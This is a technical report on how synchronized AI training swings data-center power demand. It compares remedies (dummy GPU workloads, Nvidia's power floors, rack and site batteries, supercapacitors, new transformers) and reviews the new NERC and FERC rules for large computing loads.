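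The lack of testing has practical causes. A site that hasn't opened yet has no measurements, laboratory tests usually cover single components, and faults that provide useful data are rare. An owner can also change the settings or update the UPS software, and then the old model no longer describes the site.

The depth of a voltage dip alone isn't enough to predict how much demand a site will drop. At one Virginia site, a dip to 72% of normal voltage for 67 milliseconds removed about a fifth of the demand. The following month, a slightly milder dip, to 75% for 75 milliseconds, removed all of it. The extra eight milliseconds, changed settings or a different way of measuring the voltage might explain the difference.

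Testing each site separately would also have missed the second drop of July 2026 if high voltage caused it. No single site raised the voltage enough to make others disconnect, so planners would have to simulate the whole cluster, including how each site responds to high voltage.

### What the events show about AI training

A data center can drop off the grid without training AI. The settings of the UPS and other protective equipment determine whether a site disconnects, and a server storing photographs gets the same protection as one training a model. In Texas, ERCOT has analyzed 32 events since January 2023 in which large customers cut demand by at least 100 MW during a voltage disturbance. Cryptocurrency mines were involved in 28 of them, and none involved a traditional data center.

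There is also no public evidence that power swings set off the Virginia events. Investigators found broken line equipment in both 2024 and 2026. A swing could in theory lower the voltage enough to count as a dip, but in the earlier example of a 10 MW data center on a local network, halving demand changed the voltage by only 2%. The revised rule counts only dips of at least 15%.

The events are also poor evidence for the mechanical damage Malik reported. PJM's demand was about 100,000 MW before the July 2026 drop, so its generators had to reduce their output by less than 4% on average. Plants near the data centers may have had a larger jolt, but only once or twice.

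AI does make the problem more serious, because training sites are so large. About four 1 GW campuses, close together and with similar UPS settings, could cause a drop as large as the July 2026 record, even if every GPU kept computing on backup power.

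## Can software and chip settings smooth the swings?

Power swings begin when GPUs run out of calculations to do, so the most direct remedy is to give them more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention an early attempt, a command called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1" that ran dummy workloads to smooth out demand. PyTorch is a common library for training AI models. Operators have since developed more refined versions, and Nvidia has built power smoothing into its newer chips.

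### Filling the pauses with throwaway calculations

A dummy workload typically multiplies tables of numbers and discards the results. It uses the same arithmetic units as training, so it can draw nearly as much power. In the 100 MW example, each GPU's power falls by 700 W for 1.25 seconds in every cycle. If dummy work made up the full drop, the site's demand would stay close to 100 MW instead of averaging 75 MW. Its peak would be the same, so the site wouldn't need more turbines.

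Timing the dummy work is difficult. If it starts 100 milliseconds late, demand still drops by 49 MW for 100 milliseconds. The power supplies in the racks could probably compensate for a gap of 5 milliseconds, but not one of 100. If the dummy work stops 100 milliseconds late in a 2.5-second cycle, it competes with training and could waste up to 4% of the training time, compared with 0.2% for a delay of 5 milliseconds.

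Ordinary power readings are too slow for smoothing the swings. Choukse and colleagues write that Nvidia's data center GPUs can report their power and activity as often as once a millisecond, but reliable readings take 100 milliseconds. Oracle adds that the usual readings don't show whether training or dummy work is keeping the GPU busy.

Power falls because calculations end, often at a different time from when the GPUs begin exchanging results. Starting the dummy work when the exchange begins might seem easier, but it would often start at the wrong time.

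### Three ways to tell when a GPU is idle

Firefly, the system that Choukse and colleagues built at Microsoft, runs beside the training job on the same GPU:

1. It reads the GPU's activity counters every millisecond.
2. When activity falls below a preset level, it starts multiplying matrices to bring the power back up.
3. It regularly stops and reads the counters again. The counters show only total activity, so the dummy work would otherwise hide the return of training.
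4. If training has resumed, it stays off until the next dip.

Firefly can raise a GPU's power to its TDP. But its constant monitoring uses a considerable share of the server's CPU capacity, which future training jobs may need. Firefly and the training job also share the GPU so closely that a fault in one can crash the other. A cloud provider also needs its customer's cooperation to run Firefly, because customers usually control their rented GPUs directly.

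Meta's engineers considered having the training software signal when to start the dummy work, but that would have required substantial changes to PyTorch. Their power monitoring was also too slow to act as a trigger. Ardestani and colleagues therefore describe a smoother that continuously sends instructions to the GPU's matrix-multiplication units. It generates the numbers for these instructions as it runs, so it takes up no space in the GPU's main memory or shared cache. The smoother also times its instructions. If they take longer than a set limit, that is a sign that training is competing for the same part of the chip, and the smoother stops using that part. Users turn the system on with a single setting.

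Oracle measures how quickly the GPU responds to a tiny test task. The task finishes within tens of microseconds on an idle GPU but has to wait on a busy one. A single measurement is unreliable, so Oracle averages many. In its example, each sample combines 100 tests and the software waits at most 25 microseconds for each, so a sample takes no more than 2.5 milliseconds. Two samples are enough to detect a change, which gives a reaction time of about 5 milliseconds.

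The average response time then determines what the software does. A short time means the GPU is idle, so the software starts the dummy work. A moderate time means the GPU is active, so the software changes nothing. A long time means training and the dummy work are competing, so the software stops the dummy work at once. Unlike Firefly, Oracle's software doesn't have to pause the dummy work to check whether training has resumed.

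| System | Reported slowdown of training | Published evidence | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | Under 5% | Stated results, without a power recording | May need retuning for each new job |
| Meta's smoother | Under 3% | Power recording from a region-scale training cluster | Extra energy not stated |
| Oracle's probe | "Minimal", with no figure | Power recording from an artificial workload | One processor thread per GPU; settings differ between machines |

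Meta has the strongest evidence, because its recording comes from a very large cluster. Ardestani and colleagues report that the smoother completely removed the pulses from training and that it generates a load of nearly 800 W per GB200. If that figure includes the GPU's idle power, the smoother would cut the 49 MW swing in the example to about 14 MW rather than remove it. Oracle's probe is probably the fastest of the three at detecting competition with training, but it measures activity rather than power, and two equally busy GPUs can draw very different amounts of power.

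Google took another approach with its own AI chips, called TPUs. Gan and Ranganathan (2025) explain in *Balance of power* that Google's compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, identifies the points where chips have to synchronize. The system then spreads the chip's work more evenly around those points. In a test, this cut power fluctuations by nearly half and reduced the chip's temperature swings from about 20°C to 10°C. Training slowed by less than 1%, and average power rose slightly.

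Google can do this because it designs both the chip and the compiler. Halving the swings may not be enough for a weak grid or a site with its own turbines, but the method's reported slowdown is smaller than that of Firefly or Meta's smoother.

### Nvidia's built-in power smoothing

Nvidia's *Power and Thermals*, part of its guide to GB200 systems, states that large synchronized swings cause failures "at utility, transformer level and at the UPS level". It doesn't describe any of these failures, but it shows that the main supplier of AI chips treats them as an existing problem. Nvidia added power smoothing to deal with this problem. According to Nvidia's *Power Smoothing Information*, the feature works on Blackwell chips, including the GB200, and on newer generations. Operators of older chips such as the H100 have to use other methods.

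An administrator can choose three main settings. The first is a ramp limit, which caps how fast power can rise or fall, in watts per second. *EasyRider* states that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute. At 20 MW a minute, each of the 70,000 GPUs in the example could change its power by only 4.8 W per second, so a fall from 1,000 to 300 W would take almost two and a half minutes.

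The minimum power floor is a percentage of the chip's maximum power. While the floor is active, the GPU burns extra power whenever training uses less than the floor. With a maximum of 1,000 W and a floor of 90%, the GPUs in the example would alternate between 1,000 W and 900 W, and the site's swing would shrink from 49 MW to 7 MW.

The stop delay sets how long an idle GPU stays at the floor before its power ramps down. If the delay is shorter than the pauses in training, the GPU starts to ramp down and has to ramp back up in every step, which may slow training. A longer delay wastes more energy when a job has ended. Holding all 70,000 GPUs at 900 W during a three-minute restart would use about 2.1 megawatt-hours more than letting them fall to 300 W. That costs about $210 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which seems a small price for protecting turbines and batteries from a deep drop in load.

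The chip's own power controller applies these settings, so the feature reacts quickly and doesn't need retuning for each job. It can also help when a job crashes. Firefly might crash at the same moment, just when the site most needs something to keep demand up. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a "power burner" for the next version of the system. It keeps drawing power after a job ends abruptly, then gradually reduces it. (The GB300 also stores energy in its power supplies.)

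Choukse and colleagues tested the GB200 feature on real chips with an artificial workload and a 65% floor. To estimate its effect on real training, they simulated a 90% floor using their power recording from H100 servers. In the simulation, the floor increased total energy use by 10.5%.

The increase in energy use depends mainly on how much of each cycle the GPUs spend idle. In the 100 MW example, the GPUs pause for half of each cycle, so a 90% floor would raise energy use by about 28%. If they paused for a fifth of the cycle, the increase would be about 9%, close to the simulated result.

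Newer settings may reduce this waste. In the manual for its GPU management tool, NVIDIA describes a secondary power floor that applies while the GPU is working. The chip switches to the primary floor only when its average power over a recent period falls below a set threshold. An administrator could keep a lower floor during normal training and a higher one for longer stops, although this would smooth less of the regular swing.

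### Why a 90% floor may not be enough

The GB200 doesn't allow a floor above 90% of TDP. At the top of the range, the lowest available limit on brief peaks is 110% of TDP. Choukse and colleagues calculate what this means for a 100 MW job whose utility allows only 10 MW of rapid variation:

remaining range = (110% − 90%) × 100 MW = 20 MW

The job would exceed the allowance by 10 MW even with the strictest settings. This calculation is cautious because it treats all 100 MW as GPU power and assumes that the brief peaks reach the grid. In the example used here, GPUs account for only 70 MW, so the range would be 14 MW, which is still too much. But if the racks' power supplies kept the peaks above TDP from reaching the grid, as designers usually intend, the GPUs' draw from the grid would vary only between 90 and 100% of TDP. The range would then be 7 MW, which is within the limit.

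Software such as Firefly could narrow the range by filling dips in power up to TDP. Choukse and colleagues suggest combining the two where a utility's limits are strict. Chipmakers could also lower the peaks. *PACER* (2026) presents firmware that limits brief power peaks by capping a GPU's operating frequency. This doesn't necessarily slow training. In tests of the firmware and a hardware version on common AI workloads, performance improved by 3 to 12%, because uncontrolled peaks make a chip's speed fluctuate.

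Some swings may still get through. Choukse and colleagues recommend a backup system that detects power swings at dangerous frequencies and slows the GPUs in response. If that fails, the system could disconnect whole circuits. An operator would have to use this step carefully, because disconnecting many circuits at once would itself cause a sudden loss of demand.

### How long does the GB200 feature last?

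According to NVIDIA's manual, the circuitry behind power smoothing wears down with use, and a counter shows the percentage of its life remaining. Choukse and colleagues write that the wear depends on how often the feature runs and how much extra energy it burns. They consider its expected life "reasonable" compared with the typical five-year life of a GPU, but say only real use will show how long it lasts.

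Oracle is much less optimistic. It estimates only one to two years for some newer Nvidia racks, so it considers built-in smoothing impractical as a long-term solution.

Neither side is neutral, since several of the people who wrote the first assessment worked for Nvidia and Oracle was promoting its own software. The two assessments may also be based on different amounts of use. A chip that smooths every step of back-to-back training runs should wear out sooner than one that mostly smooths the start and end of jobs.

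Operators could settle the question by publishing their counter readings. If the remaining life fell by 5 percentage points a month, the feature would last 20 months, in line with Oracle's estimate. To last five years, it could lose no more than about 1.7 points a month. Until operators publish these readings, Oracle's figure is more useful for planning because it is an actual number from a company that runs large clusters. If a site planned for a longer life and relied on the feature alone, its power swings might return while its GPUs still had years of use left.

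### Changing the training schedule

Operators can also reduce swings without burning extra power. If a site runs several separate jobs, it can start them at different times so that some compute while others pause. For two identical jobs, the combined swing at their basic frequency is:

combined swing = 2 × swing of one job × |cos(π × frequency × delay)|

If both repeat once a second and one starts half a second later, their main swings cancel.

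*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* simulates a scheduler that chooses such delays, up to a limit of four seconds, for a group of jobs. The delays averaged 2.2 seconds and reduced the mean square of the power fluctuations between 0.2 and 2 hertz by 74%, roughly halving the fluctuations' typical size. Random delays reduced the mean square by 67%, so most of the benefit comes from not starting the jobs together.

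The simulated results cover only five minutes, and jobs may drift back into step later. For example, if one job repeats at 0.40 hertz and another at 0.41, they go from opposite phases to the same phase in 50 seconds. Staggered starts can't help with the hardest case, a single job that fills the site, because all its GPUs have to exchange results together.

For a single large job, developers can overlap more of the exchange with computation. This is the most attractive remedy where it works, because it also speeds up training. Suppose better overlap cuts the pause in the 100 MW example from 1.25 to 0.25 seconds. Each step then takes 1.5 seconds instead of 2.5, and the swing at the basic frequency falls from 31.8 to 15.9 MW. However, each dip is still 50 MW deep. The frequency also rises from 0.40 to 0.67 hertz, which moves it out of the western US grid's main range of natural frequencies and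 into that of Texas. An operator in Texas would have to check whether the faster job was safer.

Less synchronized training would remove the cause of the swings, and Choukse and colleagues urge developers to explore it even though it could make models worse. If a model needed 5% more steps to reach the same quality, training would take as much extra computing time as a 5% slowdown. Few developers are likely to accept a worse model to steady power demand when they can use dummy work or batteries instead.

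Longer pauses, such as checkpoints, leave time for useful work. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes filling them with inference tasks that can wait. A scheduler predicts when the training cluster's power will drop, starts the tasks on separate inference GPUs with spare capacity, and adjusts the size of new tasks to correct prediction errors. This avoids the delay of switching a training GPU to another job and back. Choukse and colleagues give that delay as their main reason for using artificial work. But the method requires enough spare GPUs and deferrable tasks, and matching pauses that last only a second would be much harder.

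### Is dummy work a waste of electricity?

*EasyRider* criticizes dummy work for burning energy throughout a training run without providing physical protection. If the software fails to detect a dip, the full swing reaches the equipment upstream. *EasyRider* also reports that its battery prototype used 19% less energy than dummy work. However, the test used two old GPUs, and much of the difference came from the dummy work's warm-up of about 41 seconds, which would hardly matter in a run lasting weeks.

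The waste is still considerable at a large site. A 10.5% increase on an average demand of 75 MW adds 7.9 MW, which costs about $6.9 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Choukse and colleagues, who developed Firefly, agree that wasted energy is a drawback of both software and built-in smoothing.

Oracle's main argument for software is that the company could install and test it quickly on its existing machines, whereas hardware can be expensive and slow to roll out. That is a strong argument for an operator whose turbines are under strain now. But Oracle presents its software as a complement to hardware smoothing, and Song and colleagues also regard smoothing at the computing level as a useful first layer that can only supplement other measures.

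Slower training may cost more than the extra electricity. Filling every dip in the 100 MW example with dummy work would use about $2,500 of electricity an hour. If that work also slowed training by 3%, the site would lose $6,300 of computing an hour, at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

Wasted power capacity, which is scarce, may be more serious. Dummy work holds the site at 100 MW even though training needs only 75 MW on average. If a battery kept demand at 75 MW, the same supply could support about 23,000 more GPUs.

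## Can energy storage and new power equipment absorb the swings?

Energy storage can level a data center's demand without making the GPUs run dummy calculations. Storage charges while the GPUs pause and discharges while they compute, so the grid or the site's turbines supply something close to the average. Charging and discharging still lose some energy as heat. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a battery is 97% efficient in each direction. At that rate, leveling the 100 MW example at 75 MW would waste about 0.8 MW on average, compared with the 25 MW that dummy calculations would use to fill every dip.

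### Short swings and long ramps

Holding the supply at 75 MW means delivering or absorbing 25 MW for 1.25 seconds at a time, which takes little energy:

25 MW × 1.25 s = 31 megajoules, or 8.7 kWh

An electric car's battery holds several times the energy that the storage has to deliver each time. The difficulty is delivering it in little more than a second, 34,560 times a day.

Starting a whole job takes far more energy but happens rarely. Some grid operators limit how fast a large customer may change its demand. Song and colleagues report a limit of 10 MW a minute in Alberta and up to 60 MW a minute in Denmark. If the example site jumps from zero to 100 MW while its supply rises by 10 MW a minute, storage has to cover a gap that shrinks to nothing over ten minutes:

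½ × 100 MW × 10 minutes = 8.3 MWh

That is 960 times the energy of one short swing. A sudden stop leaves a surplus of the same size, so a battery that handles both needs at least 16.7 MWh of capacity and should be kept half charged.

The GPUs' built-in power smoothing can often handle these ramps without storage. Burning off the 8.3 MWh surplus after a sudden stop costs about $830 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Choukse and colleagues conclude that building enough storage for such rare events isn't necessarily worth the cost. They would leave the ramps to the GPUs and use storage for the regular swings. But GPUs can burn power only while they have electricity and cooling, so a site with its own turbines may still want a battery.

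### Capacitors, flywheels and batteries

A capacitor stores energy as electric charge, and a flywheel stores it in a spinning wheel. Neither depends on a chemical reaction, so both can charge and discharge quickly and often. They hold little energy for their size, but the short swings don't need much. Supercapacitors hold more than ordinary capacitors, though still far less than batteries. They also wear out, and manufacturers commonly rate them for about a million cycles, which the example site would reach in 29 days. The site would therefore need enough of them that each discharges only slightly per cycle.

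Batteries suit the long ramps because they hold much more energy, but they can release it only at a limited rate. At 3C, the rate that would empty a battery in 20 minutes, an 8.3 MWh battery delivers 25 MW, although each short swing uses only a thousandth of its energy. Supplying the first 100 MW of a sudden start at the same rate would take a 33 MWh battery. The required power therefore determines the battery's size in both cases, and a battery that is too small can age quickly.

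### Where should the storage go?

Storage protects only the equipment upstream of it, toward the power plant. Everything between the storage and the GPUs still carries the full swing.

| Location | Gets steadier power | Still carries the swing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rack | Distribution units, UPS, transformers, generators | Wiring and chips inside the rack | Takes up space and can introduce new faults |
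| At the UPS | Site transformers, generators | Distribution units, racks | Standby batteries may wear out early |
| At the site entrance | On-site generators or the grid | Everything inside the site | One failure can expose the whole supply |

Choukse and colleagues prefer storage in each rack to a shared site battery. When one job drives every server in step, a shared battery loses its usual advantage of serving loads that peak at different times. If the storage in one rack fails, the site's demand hardly changes. *EasyRider* adds that an operator can buy rack storage along with the racks but has to size a site battery for the eventual peak.

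The case for putting storage in the rack is weaker at existing sites and at sites that run on their own turbines. Batteries in containers outside the building don't require new racks, and they protect the machines that may take longest to repair. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* points out that capacitors in the rack work for milliseconds to seconds, while site batteries last for minutes. Choukse and colleagues also recommend adding site batteries as training clusters grow.

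Operators could smooth the swings with the UPS batteries they have already paid for, but many standby batteries charge too slowly for this use. Song and colleagues cite one study that found the approach cost-effective for AI loads, and another that found UPS batteries in use for less than 0.1% of their operating life. Smoothing the short swings would leave plenty of energy in the batteries for an outage.

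### NVIDIA's capacitors

NVIDIA has built storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks. Electrolytic capacitors fill about half the volume of each power supply and store 65 joules per GPU. In a test on one power shelf in a GB200 rack, the new design cut the peak power drawn from the grid by 30% during language model training. The measurement comes from NVIDIA, which sells the product, but it was made on real hardware during a real training job.

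The same capacitors would do little to level the main swing in the 100 MW example. That takes about 440 joules per GPU, and the capacitors' 65 joules would run out after 0.19 seconds. Storing 440 joules in the same kind of capacitor would take more than three times the volume of the whole power supply. The job in NVIDIA's test probably had shorter peaks than the example.

The capacitors could still protect a turbine's shaft. If they spread each change in power over 0.19 seconds instead of 0.05, the component at 7.6 hertz, which is fast enough to match a shaft's natural frequency, would fall from 1.3 MW to about 0.4 MW. The slower swing at 0.40 hertz would keep 99% of its size, so a battery or the GPUs' power floor would still have to handle it.

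### Stanford's battery for each rack

*EasyRider* describes a prototype that can supply 10 kW at 400 volts of direct current. It sits between the rack and the rest of the power supply. Its coils and capacitors remove fluctuations faster than about 4 hertz, and a lithium-iron-phosphate battery evens out the slower ones. The electronics respond directly to changes in current, so the smoothing continues even if the software fails.

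The battery's effect depends on the ramp limit that the designer chooses:

share of a swing that remains = 1 ÷ √(1 + (2π × frequency ÷ β)²)

Here β is the largest change allowed per second, as a share of rated power. The prototype uses 0.1, or 10% a second. At 0.40 hertz, 4% of a swing remains, so the 31.8 MW amplitude in the example would shrink to 1.3 MW.

The Stanford researchers tested the prototype with a scaled-down version of Choukse and colleagues' recording from H100 servers. The rack's power dropped by as much as 80% almost instantly, but the prototype spread the change over tens of seconds. The power it drew changed by no more than 10% of the rating per second.

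That is good evidence that the circuit works, but the limit is a generous one. For a 100 MW site, 10% a second is 600 MW a minute, 60 times as fast as Alberta allows. A stricter limit requires a much larger battery:

minimum capacity = largest change in power ÷ (β × usable share of the battery)

If the site's demand can drop from 100 MW to zero, and the operator uses only a fifth of each battery's capacity to slow its ageing, the racks would need 1.4 MWh of total battery capacity at the prototype's limit and 83 MWh at Alberta's. Rack batteries alone are therefore much better suited to smoothing short swings than to meeting a strict ramp limit.

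The predicted battery life of a decade or more assumes that the battery stays about half full. In the prototype, small errors added up, and the battery drifted to about 62% full within a few hours. Without correction, it would eventually have become too full to absorb power when demand dropped. Control software brought it back to 50% in about 20 minutes.

The parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that price, equipping the 100 MW example would cost $35 million, about a week's rent for its 70,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each. Assembly and installation would add to this, while mass production might lower it. A unit for a modern rack would have to handle more than ten times the prototype's power. The results for a whole cluster are calculations based on a single unit.

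### Combining batteries with supercapacitors

A hybrid storage system uses a battery for slow changes in power demand and a supercapacitor for fast ones. A simulation by You and colleagues modeled seven 50 MW data centers, each with a 30 MW battery and a 15 MW supercapacitor. With batteries alone, large spikes remained whenever the computing workload changed. Adding supercapacitors, with fixed rules for dividing the power changes between the two devices, left fluctuations of up to 11.5 MW from peak to trough at one data center. A neural network that adjusted those rules cut them to about 5 MW. At the worst-affected generator on the simulated grid, the frequency swing fell from 0.0151 to 0.0013 hertz.

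The network had an unrealistic advantage because it received each data center's exact demand 0.64 seconds ahead. Training is repetitive enough for short forecasts, but crashes happen without warning.

The poor result for batteries alone also depends on an assumption. If storage tries to cancel a swing but responds with a lag, part of the swing remains:

share that remains = 2πfτ ÷ √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

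In this formula, f is the frequency of the swing and τ is the storage system's response time. A battery with the 0.25-second response time that You and colleagues used would leave 53% of a 0.40 hertz swing. Their supercapacitor, with a response time of 0.015 seconds, would leave only 4%. Mohammadi and colleagues assume 0.08 seconds for a battery, which would leave 20%. Faster electronics could reduce the need for supercapacitors, but wouldn't reduce the wear on the battery.

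Mohammadi and colleagues' controller doesn't need a forecast. They tuned it in advance on ten artificial demand profiles and tested it on 20 others. In their example, demand varied between 75 and 160 MW, and a 40 MW battery and a 20 MW supercapacitor kept the power drawn from the grid between 120 and 130 MW most of the time. The battery and supercapacitor also cut a 20 MW oscillation at 0.5 hertz, the simulated grid's natural frequency, to less than 1 MW.

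The main weakness is the simulated demand, whose regular part is a smooth wave without the abrupt steps of real training. The simulation also calculates power only four times a second, so it can't represent anything faster than 2 hertz. The simulation supports using hybrid storage against slow grid oscillations, but it can't show whether the same system would protect a turbine shaft.

### The batteries at Colossus

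Batteries reportedly ease the strain on the turbines at xAI's Colossus site, but the evidence for them comes mainly from one unnamed person cited in The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026), a reprint of Malik's article. There is also some documentary support for their existence, since *EasyRider* cites a case study of Colossus by the server maker Supermicro when it discusses site batteries.

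Neither Malik nor *EasyRider* reports how much the batteries reduced the swings. Malik also doesn't say whether xAI installed them before or after the turbines reportedly cracked. If they were installed afterwards, that would suggest the operator at least partly blamed the swings for the cracks. The most useful evidence would be recordings of the turbines' output with the batteries switched on and off.

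### 800-volt power and electronic transformers

Racks are becoming so powerful that the usual 48-volt supply is impractical. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 1 MW rack would draw about 21,000 amperes at 48 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts. Song and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure that an 800-volt direct-current supply needs 45% less copper than a 415-volt alternating-current one.

Direct current also makes storage easier to add, because batteries and capacitors already use it. They can connect to the racks' circuit with fewer conversions, which lets them respond faster. Without storage, an 800-volt circuit doesn't smooth the swings any more than a 48-volt one does. Engineers also have to design the grounding and protection more carefully, because direct-current faults are harder to interrupt.

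Solid-state transformers could supply these circuits directly from a medium-voltage line. An ordinary transformer works at the grid's 50 or 60 hertz and needs a heavy iron core. A solid-state transformer converts the power to a much higher frequency, so each cycle carries less energy and the core can be much smaller. It can also control how much power it draws, which an ordinary transformer can't.

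That control makes electronic transformers attractive for AI, but if the GPUs need 25 MW more than the transformer takes from the grid, the difference has to come from stored energy. The transformer's own capacitors usually hold enough for only a tiny fraction of a second. A company that promises to smooth training swings with such a device should therefore say how much storage it includes.

Drew Baglino's Heron Power is developing electronic transformers for Nvidia servers that are due in 2027, so there are no operating results with those servers yet. Song and colleagues list reliability and insulation among the open problems for electronic transformers in general. These transformers consist of many small modules, each of which may need enough insulation for the full operating voltage. That limits how small and cheap the transformers can become. Power electronics also tolerate overloads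 less well than conventional iron-and-copper transformers, so brief peaks in demand could be a problem for the new equipment.

### Fuel cells and grid-side UPS systems

A fuel cell turns hydrogen or another fuel into electricity through a chemical reaction and has no spinning shaft that could crack. GeoPura says fuel cells smooth the power flow at some sites, but Malik's article includes no measurements to support this.

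The claim is more plausible for slow changes than for the regular swings of training. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* reports that fuel cells take seconds to minutes to respond. The example site needs a response within a fraction of a second, so a fuel cell system would probably rely on a battery or capacitors to handle the fast swings. The fuel cell could then run steadily, much as a gas turbine could with the same storage.

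A grid-side UPS, such as the one ON.energy offers, sits between the grid connection and the whole data center. It is meant both to level the power swings before they reach the grid and to keep the site connected during a voltage dip, which could prevent load drops. The swings would still reach all the equipment inside the site.

Size and efficiency are the main things to check. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* gives typical UPS ratings from hundreds of kilowatts to megawatts, so a 100 MW site would need many units working together. If all the power passes through the units' converters, each percentage point of loss wastes up to 1 MW, which costs nearly $900,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

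### The test bed in Colorado

Buyers need a way to check such promises before they connect new equipment to expensive GPUs. The National Laboratory of the Rockies set up its test site for this purpose in 2025, with GPUs and power generation in one place. One power supplier told Malik it planned to use the site to test batteries, software and other equipment meant to damp oscillations between data centers and the grid. Malik's article includes no results.

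A short test at the site could show how quickly a device responds, how much of a swing gets through, and whether two controllers work against each other, for example if a battery charges just as the GPUs start burning extra power. It couldn't show whether a battery lasts ten years. For that, a laboratory would have to cycle the same battery for months and measure how much capacity it loses. A test on a few racks also can't reproduce everything that happens when hundreds of megawatts share a weak grid connection.

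### Why do new sites have so little storage?

People told Malik that new sites have too little equipment to smooth the power swings, and they blamed the rush to build. The article doesn't mention cost or shortages as reasons.

Speed is a believable explanation, because a site battery needs its own design, permits and testing, and every month of delay loses income from the GPUs. Storage built into the racks avoids much of this because it arrives with the servers. NVIDIA says its new power supplies will also be available for GB200 racks, so this kind of storage may spread without developers having to plan for it.

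Cost may also discourage some buyers. Choukse and colleagues rate rack storage as more expensive than software or the GPUs' built-in smoothing. But *EasyRider* estimates that its design would add less than 1.25% to the price of a $3.7 million GB200 rack, so cost alone is a weak reason to leave it out. Evidence on supply is less direct. Song and colleagues cite International Energy Agency figures showing that waiting times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, but those figures don't cover batteries or capacitors.

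Storage could pay for itself by freeing power for more GPUs, but the operator would then depend on it completely. If the storage failed, the old peaks in demand would return and exceed the supply, because the added GPUs would be using the spare capacity. The operator would need backup storage or a very fast way to cut GPU power, and both take time to design and test.

A developer's incentive to buy storage also depends on who owns the generators. A developer with its own turbines pays for the repairs if they crack. At a grid-fed site, the swings may instead damage a power company's equipment many miles away, so the developer has much less reason to buy storage unless the utility insists.

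## What do the rules now require of data centers?

As of early December 2026, no mandatory NERC standard applies specifically to data centers. NERC and PJM have asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees both, to approve new rules, and Texas already has its own. Nearly all of these rules concern ride-through or the information utilities need about data centers. Very few limit the repeated power swings that, according to Malik's article, break equipment.

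### From alerts to mandatory standards

NERC began with recommendations, sending utilities and grid operators a Level 2 alert about large customers in September 2025. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* quotes a definition of "large load" that has no minimum size and covers any commercial or industrial site that could put the grid at risk. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) strongly urges companies to follow NERC's guideline on large loads but calls it non-binding.

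The replies to the first alert showed that most companies were poorly prepared, so NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for grid planners, transmission owners and grid operators:

1. Collect detailed data on each data center and use a better load model.
2. Study where losing several data centers at once could make the grid unstable.
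3. Review a site again if it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
4. Test new sites, if possible at full load, at no load and with the voltage 10% above and below normal.
5. Fix grid problems that could cut off data centers after an ordinary fault, and work with their owners to improve ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture how data centers behave during disturbances.
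7. Set up direct communication with data centers and send them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.

The companies had until 11 May to acknowledge the alert and until 3 August to answer whichever of its 33 questions applied to them. Replying was compulsory, but NERC can't penalize a company for failing to carry out the actions.

Most of the questions are about how much work an action would take, whether the company already does it and, if not, when it plans to start. None is about whether a data center has caused an oscillation or damaged a generator. NERC must give FERC an anonymized summary of the replies. The summary should show how well prepared utilities are, but it is unlikely to settle whether power swings break turbines.

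The first action does cover changes in demand, since planners should ask each data center for its maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute. That unit suits a job starting up, but not the much faster swings during a training step. In the 100 MW example, demand falls by 50 MW within 50 milliseconds, a rate of 60,000 MW per minute. But the site completes 24 cycles a minute, so its average demand barely changes from one minute to the next. An owner could therefore report a ramp rate of 60,000 MW per minute or close to zero, depending on how the utility words the question.

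On 16 July 2026, six days before the record load drop in Virginia, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards. NERC had already planned to submit its first ones by the end of the year, but FERC wrote in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) that the problem needed more certainty than a voluntary timeline could provide. It set a deadline of 31 December for the first standards and asked for a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The order binds NERC. It doesn't itself set requirements for data centers, as *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, by the lawyers Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), points out.

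NERC published its draft standards in August and accepted comments until 18 September, according to its *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026). Its board adopted the standards on 26 October. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM made separate submissions to FERC in November. NERC's standards become enforceable only after FERC approves them. Texas RE expects that approval in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *NERC Computational Load Standards*.

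### What NERC's first standards would require

The standards would apply to owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect to the grid at 100,000 volts or more. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported the same thresholds in October. NERC's original proposal in April set them at 20 MW and 60,000 volts, with more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). A 30 MW data center would have had to register under that proposal but wouldn't under the current one.

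An owner can't avoid the threshold by splitting a site's supply, because NERC counts all its grid connections together. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation from ERCOT, summarizes the August drafts of the three main standards:

| Standard | What data center owners or operators would have to do | What utilities and grid operators would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Supply data for load models, update it at least every 13 months, and document that the model matches the installed equipment and its settings | Study each new site and any major change to an existing one |
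| CLO-002 | Provide operating data, follow grid operators' instructions and train staff to receive them | Specify the data they need and keep a working line of communication |
| CLO-003 | Record the operation of circuit breakers and coordinate protective settings | Install fault and disturbance recorders if they own the site's main transformer (otherwise the data center does) |

None of the three would require a data center to stay connected during a voltage dip or limit how much its demand can swing. NERC deliberately started with processes it could adapt from existing standards and left out technical requirements that are still changing or may vary by region.

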